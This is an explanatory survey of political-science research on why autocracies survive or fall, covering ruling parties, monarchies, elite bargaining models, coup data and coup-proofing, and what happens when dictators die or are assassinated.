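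To explain survival by party strength, researchers need to measure that strength before the outcome is known, because it is easy to call Tanzania's party strong and Guinea's weak in hindsight. *All Power to the Party* defines a strong party as an organization that controls decisions and the distribution of resources, which a researcher could in principle observe while the founder is still alive. *Survival Through Strength* (2020), a working paper that proposes its own measure, criticizes earlier models for having "asserted rather than tested" the strength of institutions.

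Causation probably runs both ways. Parties seem to give their members reasons to stay, and party regimes' risk of failure remains low after adjusting for income, growth and region. But those adjustments don't capture how united the rulers were at the start, and a regime that is already secure has more time and money to build a party. The advantage in the table therefore probably overstates what a dictator would gain by creating a party, and Meng's finding suggests that many would gain very little.

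### Why monarchies last

Monarchies have the lowest failure rate, though they usually have no party. One reason is that a royal family can do some of what a party does. Michael Herb argued in a 1999 book that the Gulf monarchies last because the ruler's relatives hold the key ministries and army commands. A prince who loses a dispute still belongs to the ruling group, and the family can replace a bad king without ending the monarchy. Geddes and colleagues note that families seldom arrest or kill a king they replace. Victor Menaldo has argued that royal customs make a king's promises to his supporters more credible by settling who belongs to the ruling group and what its members can expect. Oil money and foreign protection have also helped several of these families.

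Selection also explains part of monarchies' low rate of collapse. *New Data Set*, a preprint of Geddes, Wright and Frantz's 2014 article, counts 12 monarchies that collapsed between 1946 and 2010 and only seven that survived. Egypt's monarchy fell in 1952, Iraq's in 1958 and Libya's in 1969. The remaining monarchies then ruled for decades with few further collapses, which brought the annual rate down to 2 percent. With only 19 cases, chance could easily have made the rate higher or lower.

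### The growth of personal rule

Dominant-party regimes, like military ones, have become rarer. Their number fell by about half at the end of the Cold War. Personalist regimes made up a steadily growing share of autocracies from 1946 on, and by 2010 they rivalled party regimes as the most common type.

At the rates in Geddes's 1999 data, 61 percent of single-party regimes would last thirty years, compared with 26 percent of personalist regimes and 8 percent of military ones. An autocracy therefore becomes less durable when a strongman takes over from a ruling party, but more durable when he takes over from a junta.

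Personal rule also makes a peaceful exit less likely. Personalist leaders have the most to fear from losing office, and most of their regimes have ended by force. Since 1990, democracy has followed about half of personalist regime breakdowns and two in three dominant-party ones.

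## Why do rulers and their inner circles fall out?

Insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators in Svolik's count of forced exits. Many of these insiders had helped the ruler into power and done well under him, so it isn't obvious why they would risk their lives to get rid of him. Most theories start from the difficulty of holding a dictator to a bargain.

### Promises that no court can enforce

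A ruler needs allies most when he is weak, so he promises generals and ministers a share of posts, money and decisions. Once they have made him secure, he would gain by taking that share back, and no court can stop him. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) finds this commitment problem throughout autocratic politics. A ruler may encourage investment and then confiscate the profits, or promise soldiers privileges for crushing a revolt and then withdraw them. People who expect this are reluctant to help him. If they do help and he cheats them, their only real way to punish him is to remove him.

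The allies can't trust each other either. Daron Acemoglu and co-authors modelled a ruling group in which any faction can eliminate the rest if it has more power than they do. In a group of four men with power of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest could defeat any two of the others, so none of them wants to be left in a group of three with him. Together the other three have 12, enough to eliminate him. They then leave each other alone, because if two of them eliminated the third, the stronger of the two would eliminate the weaker.

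Acemoglu's group compares the strongest man to Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief whom colleagues arrested and executed in 1953, months after Stalin's death. If we add a Stalin with a power of 20, all five men survive. The other four have a combined power of 22 and could defeat him, but the strongest of them, with 10, refuses to join because they would remove him next. The power scores are invented, and real politicians don't know each other's strength this precisely, but the example gives one reason why people who hate a tyrant may keep him in place.

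### How a ruler moves beyond his allies' reach

Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models how a ruler can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense while they try to deter him by threatening a coup. In the model, the ruler takes power in small steps that his allies cannot fully observe.

Suppose a general's present position is worth 10 to him, a successful revolt would be worth 25, and a failed one 0. Revolting is then better for him only if the chance of success is above 40 percent. If the chance is 38 percent, he stays loyal as long as the ruler keeps to their bargain.

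The ruler then replaces a garrison commander with a cousin. This could be a routine appointment, which would leave the general's position worth 10, or a power grab, which would reduce it to 8. A revolt is worth 9.5 (38 percent of 25), so the general should revolt only if he thinks a grab is more than 25 percent likely. If he waits and it was a grab, he faces the same choice later from a weaker position. The figures below, also invented, assume that each grab reduces the value of his position by another 2.

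| Successful grabs so far | Value of the general's position | Chance that a revolt succeeds | Value of revolting | How sure he must be of another grab before revolt pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 38% | 9.5 | 25% |
| One | 8 | 28% | 7 | 50% |
| Two | 6 | 16% | 4 | 100% |

After two grabs, the general gains nothing by revolting, even if he is certain that a third is coming. Each grab gives him more reason to revolt because he has less to lose, so the chance of success he needs falls from 40 to 32 to 24 percent. But the argument assumes that his actual chance of success falls faster. A ruler whose grabs angered his allies more than they weakened them would soon provoke a coup.

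Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the ruler's allies can still credibly threaten him, and "established" once they can't. His main example in *And Then There Was One!* (2012) is Stalin, who sided with Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Leon Trotsky, then with Nikolai Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and by 1929 had defeated Bukharin as well. Each victory removed someone who could have helped resist the next one.

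Secrecy may matter less than it does in the model, because other insiders usually notice when a ruler dismisses or arrests a powerful colleague. But they may still not stop him, because they all benefit if he is restrained, while only those who confront him bear the risk. When a ruler has many strong allies, each may wait for someone else to act. A large circle of powerful people can therefore restrain him less than their combined strength would allow.

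### When a council can restrain him

Carles Boix and Svolik argued in a 2013 article that regular meetings of a council, legislature or party body help allies check whether the ruler is keeping his side of the bargain. Gehlbach and colleagues use a simplified version of a model by the economist Roger Myerson to show why this can work.

Suppose a ruler has to fight off a challenge in each of two periods with the help of a general and a party boss. The ruler always survives if both men help, survives 70 percent of the time if only one does, and falls if neither does. Helping costs each man 3 per period. If the ruler survives both periods, the general and the party boss get 4 each and the ruler gets 5. Helping twice costs each man 6, so each also needs a payment of 2 after the first challenge.

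If the ruler pays both men, he keeps 1. If he secretly pays only one, the cheated man stops helping, but the other doesn't know and carries on. The ruler then has a 70 percent chance of getting 5, worth 3.5 on average, which leaves him 1.5 after the single payment of 2. That is more than he keeps by paying both, so he cheats. Both men can foresee this, so neither helps him.

If the two men sit on a council, each learns what the other received. When the ruler cheats one of them, the other expects to fight alone, with a 70 percent chance of receiving 4. That is worth 2.8 on average, which is less than his cost of 3, so both men stop helping and the ruler falls. Because the council makes it easier for his supporters to abandon him, the ruler does best by paying them both, and he is safer as a result.

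A council of allies restrains only rulers of middling strength. In the example, a ruler with less than a 60 percent chance of surviving on one man's help can't safely cheat anyone, with or without a council. If the chance is above 75 percent, each man will fight for the ruler even alone, so the ruler can cheat openly. AI systems that let a ruler rely on fewer helpers would raise that chance, and the council would lose its power to restrain him.

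Autocracies often have such institutions on paper. In Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), more than three quarters of autocratic years had a legislature, both during and after the Cold War, and about two thirds had a ruling party. Fewer than half had term limits. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a ruler only when they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers and reduces the ruler's discretion. On that view, a defence minister with his own authority over the army constrains the ruler, but a parliament that only meets to approve the ruler's decisions does not.

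However, the same access could help the minister seize power for himself. In Jack Paine's model, sharing power doesn't always solve the commitment problem, because it also strengthens the people who might revolt. Some groups seem better placed to manage this risk. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that former rebels can trust deals with their commanders because they had to delegate control to those commanders during a long war. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009) similarly argues that commanders of professional armies can credibly promise to support a ruler who shares power and credibly threaten one who doesn't.

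### What loyalty costs

Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors call the group that keeps a leader in office the winning coalition, and the wider pool its members come from the selectorate. Their selectorate theory is about how much a ruler has to pay his supporters.

Suppose a government has $100 million, a selectorate of 1,000 people and a winning coalition of 100. A challenger could promise $1 million to each of 100 backers, but after winning he may replace them with people he likes better. A backer has a one in ten chance of keeping his place, so the promise is worth only $100,000 to him. The ruler can match that for $10 million in total and keep the other $90 million. If he needed 500 of the 1,000 people, he would still have to pay each one $100,000, but he would keep only $50 million.

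Gehlbach and colleagues think this helps explain why rulers often become more repressive and steal more, even from their inner circle, as their power becomes more personal, and yet survive. The theory takes the size of the coalition as given, whereas in Svolik's model the ruler tries to change how much he depends on his allies.

Selectorate theory is hard to test because its usual measure of coalition size draws on the same Polity indicators that researchers use to measure democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone showed in 2008 that several of the theory's main statistical results did not hold up when they controlled properly for democracy. The argument about the price of loyalty may still be right, but those results are weak evidence for it.

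Rulers also have to decide how competent their aides should be. In a 2011 article, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued that a competent aide is more dangerous because he is better at judging when a plot would succeed. The general in the earlier example revolts only if his odds are above 40 percent. If they are 20 percent in three years out of four and 60 percent in the fourth, a mediocre general who can't tell the years apart sees average odds of 30 percent and never revolts, while a competent one revolts in the fourth year. Vulnerable rulers therefore have a reason to appoint loyal but mediocre aides, who are worse at warning them about other people's plots.

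### Purges and personal rule in the data

Researchers can't observe a ruler's chances of winning a power struggle with his allies, so they look for evidence of the struggle. In *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes and co-authors used eight yearly indicators to measure personalization, meaning the ruler's accumulation of power at his supporters' expense. Some of these indicators, such as whether he kills or jails officers without a fair trial, are signs of a purge, so a finding that personalist rulers purge more would be partly circular.

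In separate work on how rulers choose their coalitions, Paine reports that 43 percent of autocratic regime-years between 1945 and 2010 had a coalition centred on a personalist ruler. His example of a narrowing coalition is Uganda in 1966, when Prime Minister Milton Obote, a northerner, purged southern officers and ministers. The purge left Obote more dependent on northern officers, including Idi Amin, who overthrew him five years later.

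Data on military purges under 438 dictators between 1969 and 2003 suggest that purges tended to follow a coup, whether it had brought a new dictator to power or failed to remove the old one. For a while after a coup, the remaining officers found it hard to coordinate. Purges were not most common when a coup was most likely, so rulers do not seem to have purged whenever they felt threatened. This timing fits the part of Svolik's model in which the ruler exploits his allies' weakness, but it gives less support to the part about stealth.

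Timoneda (2020) argues that dictators in a crisis often expand their inner circle instead of narrowing it, adding members whom plotters will struggle to recruit. This reduces the plotters' share of the coalition. For example, five plotters who make up half of a coalition of ten would make up only a third if it grew to fifteen. In selectorate theory, the five new members would only add to the ruler's expenses.

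Studies generally find that rulers with institutions last longer. Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski reported in 2007 that autocrats stayed in office longer if they had as many institutions as the threats against them required. Gary Cox found that violent turnover was less common in autocracies with multiparty elections. But as with ruling parties, secure rulers may also be more likely to have institutions in the first place. Boix and Svolik's argument makes the effect of institutions even harder to isolate, because they expect institutions to work only where the ruler's allies could credibly rebel. Most data sets also don't distinguish parliaments that restrain a ruler from those that exist only for show.

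### Mugabe and Xi

Robert Mugabe had led Zimbabwe for 37 years when he dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, on 6 November 2017. The move appeared to clear the way for his wife, Grace, to succeed him. Three years earlier he had dismissed another vice-president, Joice Mujuru, and kept control. But Mnangagwa had close allies in the army, and its commander, Constantino Chiwenga, reportedly expected to lose his post or be arrested. For someone in his position, waiting might be worth 2 instead of 10, and revolting would be the better choice if its chance of success were above 8 percent.

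Soldiers took control of the capital on the night of 14 November and confined Mugabe to his house. His party, ZANU-PF, dismissed him as leader, and he resigned on 21 November as parliament began to impeach him. Gilli and Li (2021) list this as a removal by coup. But the party stayed in power. Mnangagwa became president, Chiwenga became vice-president, and ZANU-PF won the 2018 and 2023 elections. Under the rules that Geddes and colleagues use, this counts as a change of leader only.

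The new leaders faced the same commitment problem. In October 2025 the party's conference resolved to extend Mnangagwa's rule to 2030, two years past his constitutional limit, despite Chiwenga's reported opposition.

Xi Jinping has so far avoided Mugabe's fate. He became head of the Chinese Communist Party in 2012, and by the end of 2015 his anti-corruption campaign had targeted a former security chief and two of the country's most senior retired generals. In March 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to two. His more powerful posts, as head of the party and commander of the armed forces, had never had a term limit. Egorov and Sonin (2024) describe the broader change as eliminating restrictions on the paramount leader's power.

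The order of events fits Svolik's model. Xi moved against military networks first and changed the rule afterwards, when opposing him openly would have been very dangerous. Mugabe threatened men who still commanded troops. But the 2018 vote was public, so ignorance of it doesn't explain why Xi's colleagues didn't act. Some may have been too weak to resist, and others may have wanted a stronger leader after the corruption and infighting of the previous decade. We can't distinguish the two groups from the vote, because both would have voted the same way.

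Later purges are just as ambiguous. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general under Xi and long considered his ally. Xi may have been secure enough to remove anyone, or he may have had reason to fear Zhang.

### Counting quarrels after the fact

An elite split is an open break within the ruling coalition. Researchers look for signs such as ministers resigning, insiders joining the opposition, politicians running against their own party, expulsions and failed coups. By relying on these signs, they miss quarrels that the rulers settle in private, and they may count an expulsion as a split even if the person expelled never opposed anyone.

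Private quarrels are much more likely to come to light after a regime falls, because archives open, former officials write memoirs, and historians look for the disagreements that brought the regime down. Suppose serious quarrels occur in 40 percent of all years and have no effect on survival. If historians discover 90 percent of the quarrels in the final years of fallen regimes but only 30 percent of those in other years, they will record a quarrel in 36 percent of final years and 12 percent of other years. Quarrels would then look three times as common in final years, even though they caused none of the regimes to fall.

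In 1986, Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter made the well-known claim that every transition from authoritarian rule begins with important divisions inside the regime. This claim has a related weakness, because studying transitions can't show how many divided regimes survived.

A regime's collapse can also cause splits. Libya's justice minister resigned in February 2011 after Muammar Gaddafi's forces began shooting protesters. His departure helped the opposition, but the uprising was already under way. Insiders who expect a regime to fall have good reason to leave early, so a wave of defections may show only that they predicted the fall correctly.

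To find out how dangerous splits are, researchers would need to record them as they happen, in regimes that survive as well as those that fall. Such a record would include splits that the Soviet and Chinese regimes survived. In 1957 most of the Soviet party's ruling Presidium tried to dismiss Khrushchev, and he defeated them by appealing to the larger Central Committee. In 1989 the head of China's Communist Party, Zhao Ziyang, opposed the use of martial law against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His colleagues removed him and kept him under house arrest until he died in 2005, and the party still governs China.

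## When do coups succeed, and can rulers prevent them?

Insiders who turn against a ruler still have to remove him, and about half of all coup attempts fail. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) presented what became a standard list of attempts. It defines a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days.

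Powell and Thyne's list had 492 coup attempts before the last three of 2025, according to Noon Post. Those three were successful coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and a failed one in Benin. Powell and Thyne have also tentatively entered an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, which brings the total to about 496. They have announced substantial revisions, so the total will soon change.

The Colpus data set, which Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) presented in *Varieties of Coups D'état*, starts four years earlier. John Chin gave its latest totals in allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem Isn't Restricted to the Sahel Region* (2025). The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* has a longer list because its wider definition includes some popular revolts and rulers' own seizures of extra powers.

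| Data set | Period | Attempts, including successes | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950 to August 2026 | about 496 | about 247 | 50% |
| Colpus | 1946 to October 2025 | 601 | 299 | 50% |
| Cline Center | 1945 to early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |

These rates cover only coups that were attempted. Many plotters give up or go to prison before they act, and those who do act have usually waited until they thought their chances were good. A random group of discontented officers would succeed much less than half the time.

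The success rate is also a poor measure of how safe a ruler is. Suppose a country would have had ten coup attempts, five of them successful, and a new presidential guard deters four that would have failed anyway. The success rate rises from 50 to 83 percent, but the ruler is no worse off because five attempts still succeed.

Colpus separates reshuffling coups, which would replace only the ruler, from coups that would end the regime. Kim and Sudduth, in *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, report 310 attempts against autocracies between 1946 and 2010, of which 193 aimed at the regime and 117 only at the ruler. The Geddes data contain 4,587 regime-years, so a regime faced an attempt about once every fifteen years on average. Coups ended 77 regimes in the same period. If these were the successful ones among the 193 attempts, roughly 40 percent of attempts to overthrow a regime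 worked.

Coup success rates have varied considerably. Pew Research Center (2017) found that well over half of attempts succeeded between 1946 and 1969, but only a quarter of the 24 between 2010 and late 2017. In Africa, allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counted 11 successes and five failures from 2020 to the end of 2025. These recent counts are small, so a few doubtful cases would noticeably change the success rates.

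### Why soldiers join the side they expect to win

Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that during a coup, each officer tries to guess what the others will do. Most officers have political views, but they care more about avoiding a war inside the army and about not ending up on the losing side. Singh contrasted this with a battle, in which the stronger side wins, and an election, in which officers would back the side they prefer.

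Suppose ten brigades are within reach of the capital and two of them rebel. If the other eight commanders expect the coup to succeed, they join it or stand aside, and it succeeds. If the same commanders, with the same weapons and preferences, expect it to fail, they obey the government and it fails. Even if six of the eight privately favour the ruler, they may all abandon him because each thinks the others are about to.

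Geddes's game between army factions has the same structure. Singh adds an account of where the expectations come from. Plotters try to make their victory look settled, and the government tries to show that it is still in charge. The Council on Foreign Relations' guide for US officials, *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), accordingly treats information as part of the fight and warns that AI helps spread false reports.

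The leaders of the Soviet coup of August 1991 included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, who between them commanded nearly all the armed force in the country. They gave up within three days, which is difficult to explain if coups are won by the side with more force.

In Singh's data for 1950 to 2000, about two thirds of coups led from the top of the army succeeded, compared with about two fifths of those led from the middle and a little over a quarter of those led from the bottom. Singh argues that generals can present a coup as the decision of the whole army and pass it down the chain of command. Majors and colonels command troops but have to win over other officers of their rank. Junior soldiers first have to defy their own officers, so everyone else can see that the army is divided.

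Rank probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Generals also know more about the army's mood and can wait for a better moment. Rank is also hard to compare across countries, as Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023) point out in *Coup leaders*, which covers 474 coups. A colonel may be near the top of a small army but far from the top of a large one.

Chin's figures on violence fit the theory too. When the plotters did not even threaten force, usually because the army stayed united under its senior commanders, 85 percent of coups succeeded, compared with fewer than 40 percent when more than a thousand people died. Soldiers start shooting when they disagree about who is winning, so heavy casualties are mostly a sign that coordination has already broken down, rather than a cause of failure.

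### Rival forces

Measures that make coups harder are called coup-proofing. The best-studied is counterbalancing, which means building a presidential guard, militia or armed police that answers to the ruler instead of the army command. In Singh's terms, this puts armed men near the palace who won't simply follow the likely winner, because they would lose their privileges if the ruler fell.

In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin tested this with data on security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. Coups were less likely to succeed where rulers had counterweights to the army. But she found no sign that counterweights reduced the number of attempts, and attempts became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force. Officers resent losing money and status to a rival force, and they have reason to act before it is fully armed.

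Rulers tend to set up guards when they already fear a coup, which could hide a real deterrent effect. The finding about success is harder to dismiss, because if guards deter the weakest plots, the remaining attempts should succeed more often, but De Bruin found that they succeed less often.

A presidential guard can protect a ruler from the army, but its commander can also overthrow him, and Niger has seen both in three years. In July 2023 the commander of the Presidential Guard, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, overthrew the elected president he was supposed to protect. In August 2026 soldiers attacked the palace, the airport and the state broadcaster in an apparent attempt to overthrow Tchiani. According to allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes*, the guard retook the air base the mutineers had seized, with help from Russia's Africa Corps.

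### Recruitment, rotation, purges and pay

Many rulers fill sensitive posts with people from their own ethnic group. In Syria, Hafez al-Assad appointed fellow Alawites, who had reason to fear what a government of the Sunni majority would do to them. Kristen Harkness found that in Africa, attempts to build such an army often provoked coups by the officers they were meant to exclude, who could see their careers ending. Philip Roessler, also studying Africa, found that excluding a rival group from government makes it harder for that group to stage a coup but more likely that it will start a rebellion. Rebels overthrew the Assad dynasty after 54 years in which no coup had removed it.

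Rotation moves commanders between posts before they can build a personal following. It also makes it harder for a plotter to know whom he can trust in the next garrison. There is little cross-national evidence on rotation, since outsiders rarely see how often commanders move. The drawback is that troops go into action under officers they barely know.

Purges remove plotters if the ruler has identified them correctly. They tend to follow coups, as in Turkey, where the government arrested more than 50,000 people in the year after the failed attempt of July 2016. But a purge that threatens someone who still commands troops can cause a coup, as Mugabe's fall showed. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (Zhu, 2024) gives another example from Pakistan in 1999, when Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and Musharraf's supporters removed Sharif.

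Rulers can also pay officers well, which gives them something to lose. Gabriel Leon reported in 2014 that coups were more common where military spending was low relative to national income. Spending also rose more after successful coups than after failed ones, so at least some plotters got the money they wanted. But high pay goes mainly to people the ruler already worries about, and he has to keep finding the money.

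Kim and Sudduth found that autocracies with parties and legislatures had fewer reshuffling coup attempts, but no fewer attempts against the regime. Members of the ruling coalition can use a party to restrain the ruler, as in the bargaining models described earlier, so they have less reason to attempt a coup, but an excluded officer who wants to replace the people in power can't do that through the party.

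The people these measures target can respond to them. In an H-Diplo/ISSF exchange about Sheena Greitens's work on secret police, a critic objected that her theory treats the dictator as if he were deciding alone, when armies and police anticipate his attempts to constrain them. De Bruin's finding about new forces is consistent with that objection.

### The cost in war

Restrictions that prevent coups also make it harder for an army to fight, because brigades that may not train together or talk to each other directly can't easily coordinate an attack. Caitlin Talmadge made this argument in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), using Iraq's war with Iran as one of her main cases. Saddam Hussein at first promoted officers for loyalty, limited training and kept decisions in Baghdad, and his army did badly despite being much better equipped than Iran's. After serious defeats in 1986, he relaxed these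 controls for some units, and those units performed far better in the offensives of 1988.

The comparison is useful because the country, ruler and enemy stayed the same. But Iraq also gained experience and equipment over those years while Iran grew exhausted, so the relaxed controls can't explain all of Iraq's improvement. Saddam relaxed them, accepting a greater risk from his officers, only once losing the war had become the more urgent danger.

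allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* describes Niger's military as effectively two armies. Since 2023 the palace guard has had the best equipment and the safest postings, while regular units on the borders take heavy losses against Islamic State and al-Qaeda affiliates. Most accounts say the August 2026 coup attempt came from those border units. Tchiani replaced his chief of staff on 11 September, but that does little to fix the soldiers' shortage of ammunition.

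### The guardianship dilemma

Any army strong enough to protect a ruler from rebels or invaders is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. They usually conclude that rulers who face serious threats are in the worst position, because they must either arm soldiers who could overthrow them or risk defeat.

Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev challenged that conclusion in 2015. They argued that officers who seize power also take over the war, with an army whose units have just fought each other. In an invented example, if the state defeats the rebels, loyalty is worth 4 to an officer and holding power himself would be worth 10. A coup has a 50 percent chance of success.

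| | Weak rebels | Strong rebels |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a united army defeats them | 95% | 70% |
| Chance of defeating them after a coup | 90% | 35% |
| Value of staying loyal | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Value of attempting a coup | 4.5 | 1.75 |

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, an officer turns on the ruler when the rebels are weak and stays loyal when they are strong. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the danger of a coup comes from disagreement between the ruler and his officers about how serious the rebel threat is. A ruler who thinks the war is going badly may assume that his officers need him, while the officers believe they could manage without him.

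The Sahel only partly fits this argument. Soldiers in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger all seized power during severe insurgencies and justified it by saying that the government was losing, though plotters would say that whatever their real motive. The model also treats the army as a single actor. If loyalty is worth only 1 to a soldier at the front, because it means more dangerous tours with poor equipment, its value drops to 0.7 in the right-hand column and a coup becomes the better choice. Salah Ben Hammou makes a similar point without the model in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), noting that soldiers at Niger's Termit garrison mutinied in 2025 over supplies and living conditions and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

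### Do coups lead to democracy?

Blattman quotes an influential finding by Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans that the vast majority of successful coups before 1991 installed a leader who stayed in power, whereas most later ones led to competitive elections. Countries that depended heavily on Western aid were the first to hold such elections, which suggests that donors caused the change.

In 2016, Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell argued that coups make democracy more likely in autocracies, where little else might dislodge the rulers. But that same year George Derpanopoulos, with Frantz, Geddes and Wright, found that coups against dictators mostly produced new dictatorships, often with more repression. Michael Miller then reanalysed their data and concluded that, with different statistical choices, coups did raise the chance of democracy.

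Part of the dispute is about what to compare. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that 10 percent of successful coups led to democracy, while the other nine in ten led to more autocracy. The Geddes data imply that an autocracy's chance of giving way to democracy in an ordinary year was below 2.5 percent. On these figures, democracy is about four times as likely after a successful coup as in an ordinary year.

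That comparison is rough because the two sources use different units and democracy may take several years to follow a coup. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the coup, since officers often strike during a crisis that might have ended the regime anyway. The evidence that most coups replace one autocracy with another is therefore much stronger than the evidence that coups help democracy.

An election after a coup may change little. According to Modern Ghana's *Africa coups*, Gabon's coup leader, Brice Oligui Nguema, won the presidency in April 2025 with 94.85 percent of the vote. By the end of 2025, no African junta that had taken power since 2020 had handed it to an elected civilian government.

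### The coups since 2020

The 11 successful African coups between 2020 and 2025 were in nine countries, with two each in Mali and Burkina Faso. Some replaced one unelected ruler with another, as when Captain Ibrahim Traoré ousted Burkina Faso's previous coup leader in September 2022.

Chin attributes the wave partly to declining trust in governments and rising terrorist violence, which made some coups popular. He also thinks international penalties for coups have weakened. Juntas now support each other and can turn to Russia or China when Western governments impose sanctions. Outside powers can still stop a coup if they act quickly. In Benin in December 2025, a coup attempt failed after regional forces and the Nigerian Air Force intervened, according to ADF Magazine.

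New rulers may be safest soon after they take over. *The Rise Predicts the Fall* (Sudduth and Bell, 2018) estimates that dictators who overthrew a whole regime were three to five times less likely to be forced out than those who came to power through an irregular reshuffle within the existing regime. Winning by force shows potential rivals how much support the new leader has. But this protection fades as his coalition changes, and Tchiani faced his first serious challenge three years after his coup.

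Madagascar's 2025 coup is a good example of the coordination theory. Youth-led protests over power and water cuts began in Antananarivo, the capital, in late September. On 11 October soldiers from CAPSAT, an elite army unit, refused to act against the crowds and joined them. President Andry Rajoelina fled, and on 14 October CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced that the military was taking power. He promised elections within two years.

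CAPSAT was one unit and could not have beaten the rest of the armed forces if they had fought for the president, but most of them did not. The protests had already shown how isolated Rajoelina was, and CAPSAT's move gave other soldiers a reason to think he would lose power. They had also seen the same unit help bring him to power in 2009. Chin lists several other conditions that favoured success, including low violence and the involvement of senior officers in the capital. He drew up that list after the coup had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

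The event is hard to classify. Randrianirina claimed that the constitutional court had authorized him, although his council had announced the court's suspension a day earlier. Chin counts the takeover as a coup because soldiers joined the protests and then took power. He does not count Nepal's change of government in September 2025, when protesters brought down the prime minister while the army stayed in its barracks. It is also debatable whether Madagascar was an autocracy. ADF Magazine describes Rajoelina's government as elected, but most opposition candidates had boycotted the 2023 election that kept him in office.

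## What happens to a regime when its ruler dies?

The longest-serving autocrats are most likely to leave office by dying. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied autocrats other than monarchs between 1992 and 2019. Of those who had ruled for at least twenty years, 31 percent died in office, protests removed 24 percent, and coups removed 10 percent. Among personalist rulers who had lasted that long and were at least 65, half died in office.

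### Most regimes survive

*When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) compares the deaths of all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012 with other exits, such as coups, revolts and term limits. The figures below are from Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's summary of the study, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority, 2016).

| | Ruler died in office | Ruler left in another way |
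|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |
| Share of collapsed regimes followed by democracy | 30% | 46% |
| Ruler's average time in office | 16 years | 7 years |

About ten of the 79 regimes had therefore collapsed by the following year, and only about three of those gave way to democracy. Uzbekistan is a more typical case. When Islam Karimov died in September 2016 after 25 years in power, the chairman of the Senate was supposed to succeed him under the constitution. The prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took over instead, and the political system carried on as before.

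The regimes that collapsed after a ruler's death were mostly built around one man. Highly personalized dictatorships collapsed after 22 percent of rulers' deaths, compared with 6 percent for those with stronger institutions. Recent protests or coups also raised the risk of collapse.

The gap between 87 and 43 percent makes a ruler's death look safer for the regime than it is, because many coups and revolts are attempts to end the regime. At the average failure rate of 4.9 percent a year, 22 percent of regimes would fall within five years. In the five years after a ruler's death, 24 percent fell, so these regimes were about as likely to fall as the average regime.

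### Who lasts long enough to die in office

But these regimes were already unusual. Rulers who died in office had been there for 16 years on average, so insiders who wanted to remove them had had plenty of time to try. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue that such a ruler leaves behind people who mostly chose to support him. They want to keep their posts, so they have good reason to agree on a successor quickly.

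As with old regimes, there is a selection effect, because the most vulnerable rulers have usually lost power before they can die in office. We therefore can't infer from the 87 percent figure what would happen if a randomly chosen autocrat died tomorrow.

Selection also means that a ruler's death may increase the risk of regime failure more than the comparison with ordinary years suggests. Regimes more than 30 years old failed at about 3 percent a year, or 14 percent over five years. If the regimes of dying rulers were otherwise that secure, the death raised their five-year risk from 14 to 24 percent. The 14 percent baseline is a guess, since nobody can observe how these regimes would have done had their rulers lived.

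### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) got around this problem by comparing leaders killed by assassins with leaders who survived an attempt by luck. Jones and Olken searched three American newspapers for attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, excluding coups, as well as plots that never led to an attack. They found 298 attempts, of which 59 killed the leader.

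Jones and Olken's main comparison uses the 251 attempts in which the assassin fired the gun or set off the bomb, because from then on the outcome is largely chance. In 1976, for example, a grenade bounced off Idi Amin's chest and killed several bystanders instead. They also adjusted for the type of weapon, since guns killed the leader about 30 percent of the time and bombs 7 percent.

If chance decided which leaders died, the countries where leaders died and those where they survived should have looked alike in the year before the attack. They were similar in democracy, war, energy use (a stand-in for income), and the leader's age and time in office. Of the eight characteristics tested, only population differed clearly, and one difference in eight could be due to chance.

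Jones and Olken found that a transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an assassin killed an autocrat than after an attempt failed. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow institutional rules, and these effects seemed to last at least ten years. They found no such effects when the target was a democratic leader. The 59 deaths include democratic leaders such as John F. Kennedy, so the estimate for autocrats rests on fewer than 59 cases.

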